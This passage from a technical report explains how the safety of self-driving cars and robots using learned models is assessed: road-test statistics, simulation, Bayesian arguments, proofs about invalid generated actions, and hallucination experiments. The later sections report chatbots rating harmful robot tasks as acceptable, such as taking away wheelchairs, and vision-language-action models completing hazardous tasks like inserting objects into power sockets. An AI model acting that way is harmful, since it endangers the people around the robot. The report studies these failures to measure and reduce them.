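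An observer can start with more favorable beliefs, but the test then adds little to them. In one example, to expect a million hours of operation after a test of only 1,000 hours, the observer essentially has to expect it before the test begins.

Very reliable software is still possible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some complex products have proved extremely reliable over years of use in many copies. But it is difficult to know beforehand whether a new product will be as reliable.

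### How far cars would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for RAND, applied the same statistics to automated cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

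| What the test should show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to show the improvement in deaths, but three years to show it in crashes. Confirming an improvement of only 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

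A later engineering paper, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), objects that RAND and two companies relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters most for estimates about very safe cars, such as the one by Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, that it would take 30 billion miles to show a 99.9% improvement. It matters little for the RAND figures, because the first row of the table does not use the normal distribution and the other rows assume around 100 deaths, injuries or crashes, enough for the approximation to work well.

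So road tests done before self-driving cars go on sale can show whether they crash more often than human drivers, but not whether they kill people more often. Crash rates are an uncertain guide to death rates for a learned model, because it might avoid nearly all parking bumps and still fail to recognize an overturned truck when driving at full speed.

### Larger fleets

On a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400 years that 100 cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly" and asked why anyone would test so few. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before mass release. A fleet of 100,000 cars in public hands can show that the design was safe enough, but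 people will already have died if it wasn't.

Jones's arithmetic is correct, but Strigini is right that it applies to a different question. A society might still choose to learn from a large fleet, especially if it accepts the earlier RAND argument that waiting leads to more deaths. It could limit the danger by releasing the cars in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method in which safe operation of a small fleet gives enough confidence to allow a slightly larger one.

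Pooling the miles also assumes that the cars are identical and that they drive in the conditions in which people will later use them. Neither is likely to remain true for long. Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience. Jones's fleet would cover about 12 million miles a week, so it would need 23 weeks with unchanged software to reach 275 million miles. If the manufacturer updated the model every week, no version would reach that total. At the human rate, 12 million miles would bring about 23 reported crashes and 0.13 deaths, so the manufacturer would notice within a week if a new version doubled the crash rate, but would not notice a doubled death rate that quickly.

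### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulators can provide test hours that would be impractical to accumulate on roads. If 10,000 copies of a simulator each ran at ten times normal speed, they would complete 3 × 10⁸ hours in about four months. By 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on real roads, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

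Simulated hours are only meaningful if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the model fail. Braking distances are easier to simulate than glare on a dirty lens or the behavior of a drunk pedestrian. A failure that occurs once in 100 million hours may well depend on something the simulator's developers never thought to include, in which case even a perfect record in simulation is no evidence that the failure won't occur.

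The great advantage of simulation is that a company can repeat the whole test after an update. But the company must then check again that results in the simulator match results on the road. A new version might interpret artificial images better without improving on real ones, particularly if the developers trained it in the same simulator.

Much simulated driving is uneventful, so developers often use rare-event sampling to concentrate on dangerous scenes and then correct for having done so. Suppose a pedestrian runs out from behind a bus at night once in 10,000 hours of driving. The developers simulate 10,000 such scenes, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20:

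collisions per hour = 1/10,000 × 20/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Ordinary driving would take about 100 million hours to produce 20 such collisions. More elaborate versions, called importance sampling, let a program choose the scenes. They weight each failure by how likely its scene is in normal driving, divided by how often the program chose it.

The answer is only as accurate as the figure for how often the scene occurs. If the pedestrian actually runs out once in 1,000 hours, the collision rate is ten times higher than estimated. The method also leaves out any dangerous scene that the program never tries. This gap is serious for foundation models because they can make errors in scenes that no person would find difficult, such as a street with an advertisement showing a cyclist.

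After an update to the model, the company can keep its exposure data, because pedestrians run out from behind buses as often as before. It has to measure again what share of these encounters end in a collision. It should also search for new kinds of dangerous scene, because a program that has learned to find the old version's weaknesses may miss those of the new one.

### Evidence from before the test

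Before a car goes on the road, its developers have reviewed the design, tested the parts and probably added protections around the model. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad applied to a monitor's logs, an assessor can count such evidence but must assume the worst about everything they cannot justify.

Zhao and colleagues used the method on RAND's question. The assessor starts with confidence a that the car meets an ambitious target, g deaths per mile, and wants 95% confidence that it meets a looser limit, b. If the car drives without a death, the required distance is

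n = ln[19(1 − a) / a] / (b − g).

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The researchers set b to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g to a hundredth of that. With 90% initial confidence, the car must drive 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, and with 10% it must drive 476 million. For an initial confidence of 50%, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's result, and for 95% it gives zero.

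Much of the argument therefore depends on the initial confidence rather than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could be reasonable if a simple safety system, without machine learning, can stop the car whenever the learned model fails. Engineers can check such a system by established methods, but they have much less basis for 90% confidence in a vision-language-action model that drives alone. Even for conventional systems, Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare often turn out to be wrong.

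A single death greatly increases the amount of evidence this method requires, as a single failure did for the monitor. To show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with 90% initial confidence needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one.

These figures also treat each mile as independent. Salako and Zhao find that this assumption is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes the result too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, an assessor should have less confidence after a perfect record than after a record with a few failures. One explanation is that scattered failures show the test included difficult conditions.

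Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more miles without a death an updated version needs to drive after the old version has completed its 69 million. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. With 99% confidence, it needs 19 million. With 80% confidence, little of the earlier evidence carries over, and the new version needs 170 million miles, more than twice what the old version needed.

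For a retrained foundation model, 99% confidence would be hard to justify. A manufacturer is more likely to be able to keep using its evidence if the safety claim rests mainly on a simple protective system that stays the same while the model changes. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate for such a car only as a first approximation. Each new version of the model can fail in new ways, some of which the protective system may not have been designed to stop.

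## Why generated actions can be invalid even with perfect perception

Some of a robot's mistakes come from the way its model generates output. These would remain even if the robot knew the exact position of everything around it, unlike the many mistakes that better cameras and more training data remove. Researchers first explained such mistakes in text, and part of that explanation also applies to movement.

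### Why language models guess

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that this training leads to false statements even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

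Their proof compares producing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can act as a judge if it accepts the answers to which it assigns a high enough probability, and its mistakes as a judge set a minimum for its mistakes as a writer:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − V/E − δ.

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text. Both are small for a newly trained model asked about birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

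Hallucination is avoidable despite the bound. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and later training can teach a language model to abstain too. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing at 10% confidence gains a tenth of a point on average. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the average score only above 90% confidence.

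Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of scoring on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if the answers differed. This reduced errors, but under ordinary scoring it also lowered every model's accuracy; Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. When the question included a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

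### What carries over to actions

Robot benchmarks usually count completed tasks, so a robot gets no credit for standing still when an instruction makes no sense. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the training data of vision-language-action models (VLAs). Each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some developers also cut out the moments when the robot is motionless, so the model is never trained on an example of waiting.

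Jang and colleagues gave six VLAs an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every trial, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them.

Models that plan in words respond better to such prompts. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) includes 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Google's planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 16.5% of them, and 93.6% with the best prompt. A planner that declined everything would score 100%, so the 93.6% is useful only together with how often the planner refuses reasonable requests.

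The statistical limit applies less directly to physical actions. A robot cannot know which drawer holds the knives in an unfamiliar house, because the location is arbitrary, like a person's birthday. But a cup falls in a regular way that a model can learn, as it can learn grammar. The formula is hard to apply to movement because a robot can grasp a cup in countless slightly different ways, so V/E has no obvious value. Abstaining also helps less, because a controller often has no safe equivalent of "I don't know".

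### Two safe choices with an unsafe gap between them

Soh and Lim (2026) take a geometric approach in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*. They define an action hallucination as a generated action that breaks physical or environmental constraints, such as a path through a solid object. Their main results assume that the model has all the task-relevant information about the scene, so any invalid action must come from the generator.

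A simple model trained on recordings of a robot passing a kitchen island on the left and on the right may average the two paths and steer the robot into the island. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this tendency as a reason for using generative methods such as diffusion and flow matching. These methods gradually turn random numbers into a movement, and some starting numbers lead to the left while others lead to the right. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such methods can represent several strategies without averaging them, but they do not guarantee that the resulting movement is physically feasible.

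Soh and Lim prove that averaging cannot disappear completely. The generator is continuous, meaning that its output never jumps as the noise value changes gradually. If a noise value that sends the robot left is gradually changed into one that sends it right, the path also shifts gradually from left to right, and at some point it leads into the island. Nearby noise values also produce paths into the island, so the probability of an invalid path is above zero.

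They also calculate a minimum for that probability:

share of invalid actions ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q.

Here pᵢ is the probability of safe choice i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. W is half the width of the unsafe gap, L is the fastest rate at which the action can change as the noise changes, and q is a small tail term for extreme noise values. If the gap is 10 cm wide and one unit of noise can shift the path by at most 50 cm, W/L is 5/50, or 0.1. With 45% of the probability on each side, and ignoring the tail term, the minimum is

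2 × [Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.45) + 0.1) − 0.45] ≈ 2 × (0.490 − 0.45) ≈ 0.08.

In this example, 10% of the paths are invalid, because the two safe choices add up to only 90%. The invalid share cannot fall below about 8% however long the developers train the model, because at this ratio two equally likely choices can have at most about 46% each.

The generator can lower the minimum by almost always making the same choice. If it goes left 99% of the time, the minimum falls to about 0.4%. Soh and Lim present this as a conflict between diversity and safety, but a robot loses little by always going left while the left is free. The problem returns when the left is blocked. *MARS Policy* (2026) contrasts flow matching with deterministic policies, which produce one action for each observation and need no noise. If such a policy is continuous and goes left in one scene and right in another, it must still produce intermediate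 paths for some intermediate scenes.

In a small experiment, Soh and Lim trained diffusion and flow-matching models on two-dimensional actions from separate safe strips. Every training example was valid, but the models also generated actions in the gaps between strips. The share of invalid actions grew with the number of strips and with W divided by the estimated L.

They suggest making the choice discrete, so that one part of the system picks left or right and the generator then produces a movement for that side only. Some VLAs already output only discrete tokens. The FAST method, described in *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026), compresses movements into such tokens. The topological proof does not cover these models, though the same paper considers them less capable of representing several alternative movements. A discrete choice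 can also be wrong. *VQActFlow* (2026) notes that earlier discrete methods commit to a choice in a single prediction, so a robot that picks the blocked side may follow a smooth path into the obstacle.

### Tight tolerances

A robot can also miss when only one kind of action is safe, if that action must be precise. To pick up a mug from the side, a gripper must be level, at the right distance, and pointing toward the mug. Soh and Lim describe the grasp with seven numbers, but a good grasp can vary only in its height and its angle around the mug, so almost every combination of the seven numbers is a bad grasp.

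A valid grasp has only a small tolerance in each of the other five dimensions. Halving all five tolerances reduces the volume of valid grasps by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, so the generator has to concentrate its output 32 times as densely to succeed as often. Making them ten times tighter requires 100,000 times the density.

Soh and Lim show that a smooth generator must *collapse*, *fold* or *hallucinate*. Collapsing squeezes a wide range of noise values into a tiny range of actions, and folding maps many separate ranges of noise to the same actions. Hallucinating here means missing the mug. In theory each step of flow matching is reversible, so these models can't fold and have to collapse to avoid hallucinating. Large changes in the noise then barely change the action, which makes it harder to search for a better one by adjusting the noise.

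Precision is a less serious obstacle than the gap between two choices, because a generator can narrow its outputs gradually over many refinement steps. If each step shrinks distances by at most 20%, halving the tolerance for the mug raises the minimum number of steps by only about three. But each step takes computing time, and a fast control loop leaves little time for extra steps.

A second remedy is projection, in which the model generates a rough grasp and a conventional controller adjusts it to the nearest feasible one, perhaps using touch sensors. This works well if engineers can describe what is feasible, which is easier for a mug than for a crumpled towel. Projection does not detect when the robot has picked up the wrong mug.

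### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over many steps. Soh and Lim count a step as successful if the action is valid and the robot can still reach its goal in the steps that remain. If the model succeeds at no more than 99% of steps, its chance of completing 100 of them is at most

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The model would need to succeed at 99.99% of steps to complete the task 99% of the time. The calculation doesn't depend on errors being independent, because the model's chance of success at any step is at most 99%, whatever happened before.

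Many VLAs generate a chunk of several movements at once, which reduces the number of decisions. With ten chunks of ten steps, each chunk must succeed 90.4% of the time to match the original 37%. Longer chunks are harder to get right, because the robot commits to movements before it sees the effects of the earlier ones. A common compromise is to generate a long chunk, carry out only the first part and then generate a new one.

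Replanning at intermediate goals helps much more. If the robot checks its work after every ten steps and has time to repeat a failed stage once, each stage succeeds about 99.1% of the time and the whole task about 91% of the time. This assumes that the check catches every failure and that the robot can try again, as it could after dropping a towel but not after breaking a glass.

### Checking more candidates

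A planner can also generate several plans and use a verifier, such as a simulator or a second model, to pick one. The planner carries out the first plan that the verifier accepts, or does nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Soh and Lim prove that

chance of carrying out an invalid plan ≤ q × f,

where q is now the maximum number of plans checked and f is the chance that the verifier accepts an invalid one. This is an upper bound, and the actual chance is often much lower. But every further invalid candidate gives the verifier another opportunity to make a mistake.

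If 5% of a model's plans are valid, and the verifier accepts 90% of valid plans and 1% of invalid ones, a planner that checks up to ten candidates carries out a valid plan 35% of the time and an invalid one 7% of the time. The rest of the time, it does nothing. With up to 50 candidates, the figures for valid and invalid plans rise to 78% and 16%, so the robot completes more tasks but also carries out invalid plans more often.

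Generating better candidate plans improves the result more than generating more of them. If half the plans were valid, about 1% of accepted plans would be invalid, compared with 17% before. Better candidates are especially important for long tasks. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps produces a valid 100-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts, and with the same verifier, 99.8% of accepted plans would be invalid. A planner that doubled the share of valid plans in each round would need about 15 rounds to make most of them valid. It could achieve each doubling by ruling out many plans at once, such as every plan that begins by carrying a tray through a closed door.

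The proof assumes that the verifier's false acceptance rate is at most f for every invalid plan. This is optimistic for a learned verifier, because searching for plans that it accepts may select the kinds of plan it misjudges.

### How far the proofs reach

The limits on long tasks and on verifiers apply to any kind of generator, but the other two results concern continuous generators and depend on how much the model decides at once. If a robot chooses only its next tenth of a second of movement, going straight toward the island may still be safe, because it can turn later. Soh and Lim acknowledge this, but point out that the problem returns at the level of the whole task, because a robot that keeps putting off the choice eventually runs out of room to turn.

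Assuming perfect perception is generous, because real robots also misjudge where things are. But Soh and Lim's experiments are much simpler than real robot operation, and they do not show how many real failures come from these causes.

Soh and Lim conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust VLAs. Their topological proof shows that the share of invalid actions can't be exactly zero, but safety targets don't require zero. A larger model could reduce the share by switching more sharply between left and right. Reducing it to one in 100 million with the 10 cm gap would require the generator's output to be able to change at a rate of about 4,000 km per unit of noise. A change that steep is effectively a discrete switch, so it makes sense to build the switch deliberately, where engineers can test it.

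These percentages don't measure how often dangerous failures happen. The 8% applies only when the model gives two separate choices equal weight, and a robot may spend most of its day in situations with one obvious path. An invalid action may also be harmless, for example if a motor controller refuses a command to bend a joint too far.

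## Experiments on hallucination in robots

In some robots, a language model writes a plan and a separate controller carries it out. In others, a single vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the movements directly. Researchers have found hallucinations in both designs, but by different methods. They can compare a written plan with a list of what is in the room before the robot moves. Many VLAs produce no text, so researchers have to infer hallucinations from what the robot does.

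### Plans that include missing objects

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as planners for household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model received an instruction and a text list of the objects in the scene, and had to produce a set of goals, such as "the soap is in the washing machine", for other software to turn into movements.

The researchers created conflicts between the instruction and the scene in four ways. They mentioned an irrelevant object that was missing from the scene, deleted a needed object from the scene, renamed objects with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. In the last case, a model might be told to put soap into a washing machine when the scene contained only a table and a plate. The correct response was to produce no plan.

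Twelve models received 2,574 of these prompts. The table shows how often some of the models included the missing objects in their VirtualHome goals.

| Model | A needed object deleted | Whole scene replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 39% | 47% |

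The models rarely made this mistake when the instruction and scene agreed. In those cases, only 1.0% of the objects in GPT-4o's goals were absent from the scene, compared with 36.8% when the whole scene was wrong for the instruction. Most models also did better in BEHAVIOR, whose instructions describe simple placements, than in VirtualHome, where an instruction such as "write an email" requires the model to work out which objects to use.

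Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when it reasoned before answering. A possible cause appears in the reasoning of two smaller models, which correctly wrote that the scene contained no washing machine, then assumed there must be one because the task required it.

To reduce hallucination, the researchers asked three of the smaller models to revise their goals. A general warning that the answer did not match the scene reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's hallucination rate in replaced scenes from 66% to 59%. Naming the missing objects reduced it to 25%. But software that can identify the missing objects has already found the error, so it could reject the plan instead. This check is easy to build and test if the list of objects is right.

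The check would not catch every bad plan. When a scene had no washing machine, one model set the goal of turning on the shower instead. *HEAL* did not count this as a hallucination because every object in the plan exists, but following the plan would flood the bathroom floor if the drain were blocked.

These percentages are for prompts designed to make the models fail, and no robot carried out the plans. How often a household robot would make such a plan also depends on how often people ask for things that aren't there. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Later models may do better, although the newer Google planner tested in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* still seldom refused without special prompting.

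### Carrying an object that was never grasped

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "state hallucination" for cases where a robot acts as if it had achieved something that it hasn't. For example, a robot closes its gripper beside a bowl, moves the empty gripper over the stove, and opens it.

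The researchers labeled three kinds of hallucination. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in empty space without touching the object. If it touches the object and then loses it, the grasp has failed, but they did not count it as a hallucination. In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper moves toward the destination without the object. In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing to release. In simulation, the researchers could check each event against the true positions of the robot and the object.

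They tested two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, on tasks that involved picking something up and putting it somewhere else.

| Share of all simulated trials | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70% | 40% |
| Grasp hallucination | 70% | 39% |
| Transport hallucination | 38% | 8% |
| Place hallucination | 16% | 2% |
| Task failed | 74% | 58% |
| Task failed and a hallucination occurred | 60% | 37% |

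A hallucination therefore occurred in about 81% of OpenVLA's failures and 64% of π0.5's. These shares depend heavily on the definition of hallucination. A robot can also close its gripper on air because it misjudged a distance by a centimeter, and "hallucination" seems too strong a word for that. Moving the empty gripper across the room as if it held an object is better evidence of a false state, and π0.5 did so in only 8% of trials.

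Lee and colleagues also examined attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of the image when it generates an action. In successful trials, attention was concentrated on the gripper and the target object. Just before a hallucinated event, these areas received less attention and the background received more. The researchers illustrate this pattern with representative trials, so it is unclear how consistent the pattern is. It also does not establish that the shift in attention causes the failure, since a poor view of the target object could cause both.

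The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many features. Some features were strongly active around hallucinations and weakly active in successful trials. The researchers then trained each VLA further to suppress five of these features and strengthen five that were associated with success.

This repair reduced OpenVLA's hallucinations from 70% to 44% of trials and raised its success rate from 26% to 58%. For π0.5, hallucinations fell from 40% to 23% and success rose from 42% to 54%. In 50 trials with a real robot arm, success without any hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points, or ten trials at most.

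On average, the repair preserved 89% of the behavior that had been correct before and made the other 11% wrong. The repair is worthwhile for a robot that usually fails, but a manufacturer with a working product would have to find out which behaviors the repair had broken.

### Testing for memorized motion

A robot can also succeed without using its cameras properly. Suppose the bowl was always 30 cm to the left of the stove in the training recordings. A VLA that had only memorized the motion would pass every test with the bowl in that position.

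Perturbation tests expose this weakness by changing the scene or the instruction. A robot is not using the images if it still reaches for a bowl's old position after someone moves the bowl, and it is not using the words if it performs the old task after the instruction changes. Jang and colleagues gave VLAs an empty instruction, and most still performed the old task.

Many researchers run such tests on variations of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. OpenVLA's 26% success rate before the repair was measured on one variation, LIBERO-Plus, with changes in lighting and background. Another, LIBERO-PRO, includes versions with swapped objects. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, completed 786 of 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes, or 98%. A published policy trained for robots had completed 50%.

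Astra was probably not repeating a memorized motion, because the guidance it received contained no reusable coordinates or action sequences. The comparison with the trained policy is less informative, because Astra also had software that converted points in the image into positions in the scene.

### Errors of judgment

A robot can recognize every object and move exactly as intended, yet still do something it should have refused to do. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt et al., 2024) tested whether four chatbots available in December 2023 could identify tasks a robot should refuse. The researchers, from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of what the cameras saw, then asked it to rate tasks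 as acceptable or unacceptable.

Microsoft's Copilot accepted one harmful task, Google's Gemini accepted three, ChatGPT accepted eight, and HuggingChat, which used Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten. All four accepted the task of taking mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, away from the people who use them.

Errors in perception cannot explain these answers, because the prompt guaranteed that the descriptions would be accurate. The chatbots apparently reacted more to the name of a harm than to the harm itself, since all four rejected "sexual predation" but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

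Some of the tasks involve deliberate abuse, but the mobility aid task could easily arise in ordinary use. A robot clearing a bedroom floor might put a walking frame out of its owner's reach. A caregiver might also have a good reason to move a wheelchair. The prompt did not mention permission, so the robot should ask first.

Azeem and colleagues consider a model unsafe if it fails once, much as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed its first tests. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether to put a model in a robot, but it does not produce a failure rate. The researchers ran each set of questions only once. Lindahl (2025) writes in a summary for Carnegie Mellon that robots failed the tests. In fact, the chatbots filled in a table and never controlled a machine.

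*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in VLAs that did control a robot. It pairs safe and unsafe tasks that require nearly the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot and inserting it into a power socket. The safe task shows whether the robot has the necessary skill. Without the safe task, a robot that accidentally dropped the object on the way to the socket would look cautious.

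The researchers trained four VLAs on safe tasks only. As the VLAs got better at those tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. In simulation, one of them, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones. It reached the point where harm was imminent in 61% of the hazardous trials, so when it caused no harm, the reason was often poor execution. The researchers also tested π0 on a real robot arm, using harmless substitutes for the hazards and a soft mannequin for a baby. There it completed 46% of the safe tasks and 40% of the hazardous ones.

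Adding examples of refusal to the training data reduced hazardous completions on the real arm from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss of success on safe tasks. In these examples, the robot approaches the object and then returns to its starting position. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so it is uncertain whether the robot would refuse an unfamiliar hazard.

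### What current models can do

General-purpose language models have only recently become able to control robots without a trained controller. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

A test from November 2026 shows rapid but uneven progress. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

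The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk to a goal without moving a package. Together, though, the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

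A successful episode can still include a hazard. A model passes the plant-watering task if it spills no more than 20% of the water, and the coffee task if it spills no more than 5%.

Results on other tests vary widely.

| Test | Robot | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Simulated arm | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |
| Ember-0 | Real pair of arms | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41% |
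| RoboDojo | Simulated pair of arms | GPT-6 Astra | 22% |

The robotics company XDOF tests models on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

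*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. Astra averaged 22%, higher than any of the 40 publicly listed robot policies, while the older GPT-5.5 averaged less than 1%. Astra did well on tasks that required understanding but little precision. It solved 40% of the equation tasks, where no listed policy reached 5%, but it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time. In one episode, it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. In trials on real robots, unsafe actions damaged equipment.

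Speed is another obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robotics company Galbot (2026) paused the simulation whenever the model was computing. A 30-second walk took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. A real robot that is losing its balance cannot wait 40 seconds for its next command.

### Whether errors in text lead to errors in action

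*HEAL* examined written goals without any movement, and Lee and colleagues examined movement without asking the VLAs to describe the scene. Neither experiment can establish that a model that hallucinates in text will also hallucinate in action, or that one error leads to the other. To support either claim, researchers would have to measure both kinds of error in the same model and the same scenes.

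A better experiment would use a VLA that can also answer questions. After each attempted grasp, the researchers would ask whether the gripper is holding the bowl, check the answer against the simulator, and record what the robot does next. If the robot moved its empty gripper to the stove in 60% of the trials with a wrong answer and 10% of those with a right one, the two errors would clearly be related, but glare on the bowl could cause both. To test whether the text affects the movement, the researchers would have to insert a false sentence and leave the images unchanged, as others have done with driving models.

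A model that writes accurate text can still act poorly. GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's hallucination benchmark but failed 78% of its RoboDojo trials. Zhang and colleagues saw it lift objects to the wrong height or approach them at the wrong angle even when it seemed to understand the task. These errors are mostly failures of physical skill, and making fewer false statements might not prevent them.

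The hazardous tasks are more interesting because the required knowledge can be put into words. When Chen and colleagues tested a separate vision-language model on the scenarios, it recognized all the electrical and fire hazards. The VLAs still completed tasks involving both kinds of hazard. The researchers suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass what a VLA's original model had learned about danger. This is plausible but unproven, since the model that recognized the hazards was not the one inside the VLAs.

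### What a few hundred trials cannot show

If GPT-6.2 Astra repeated the humanoid tasks in many new scenes, its success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. This range is narrow enough to show that the model improves on older ones. But it applies only to these ten tasks, and success on one task, such as the piano task, is a poor predictor of success on another, such as the laundry task.

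Measuring rare failures requires far more trials. The best safety result in these experiments is two hazardous completions in 500 trials (0.4%), after refusal training. The 95% upper bound on that rate, calculated by the method behind the rule of three, is 6.3/500, or about 1.3%, so the robot might still carry out one hazardous instruction in 80. For each of the three hazards with no completions in 100 trials, the upper bound is 3%.

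More trials of the same kind would narrow these ranges but would not produce a dangerous failure rate per hour, because a success rate does not separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. Artificial Analysis starts every scored episode afresh, so its test cannot reveal a fault that develops over a whole day of work. According to 量子位, people review XDOF's trials and label collisions and failed grasps, which provides some of the missing information. An engineer could combine the collision counts with the hours of operation and the force of each impact to begin estimating how often the robot creates a hazard.

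## Experiments on whether false language changes how a car drives

A driving model may generate the sentence "the road ahead is free" and then speed up because of it. Or the same misread image may have led to both the sentence and the acceleration, in which case correcting the sentence would not change how the car drives. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the text while keeping the camera images fixed, then checking whether the planned path changes. The robot experiments lacked this step. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing driving models, distinguishes reasoning that informs a car's actions from reasoning that accompanies them without affecting them, and researchers have found examples of both.

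### False sentences inserted before the plan

In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a small driving model they built at Munich University of Applied Sciences. GridDriver combines images from six cameras into a top-down map of the surroundings. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the map, a route instruction and, in one version, the ego state (data on the car's own speed and motion). It outputs a plan of six points for the car to reach over the next three seconds. It can also write a one-sentence explanation first, which the plan can then draw on.

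The researchers replaced the explanation with their own sentences on frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and measured how much the planned distance changed.

| Inserted text | Situation | Frames | Change with ego state | Change without ego state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
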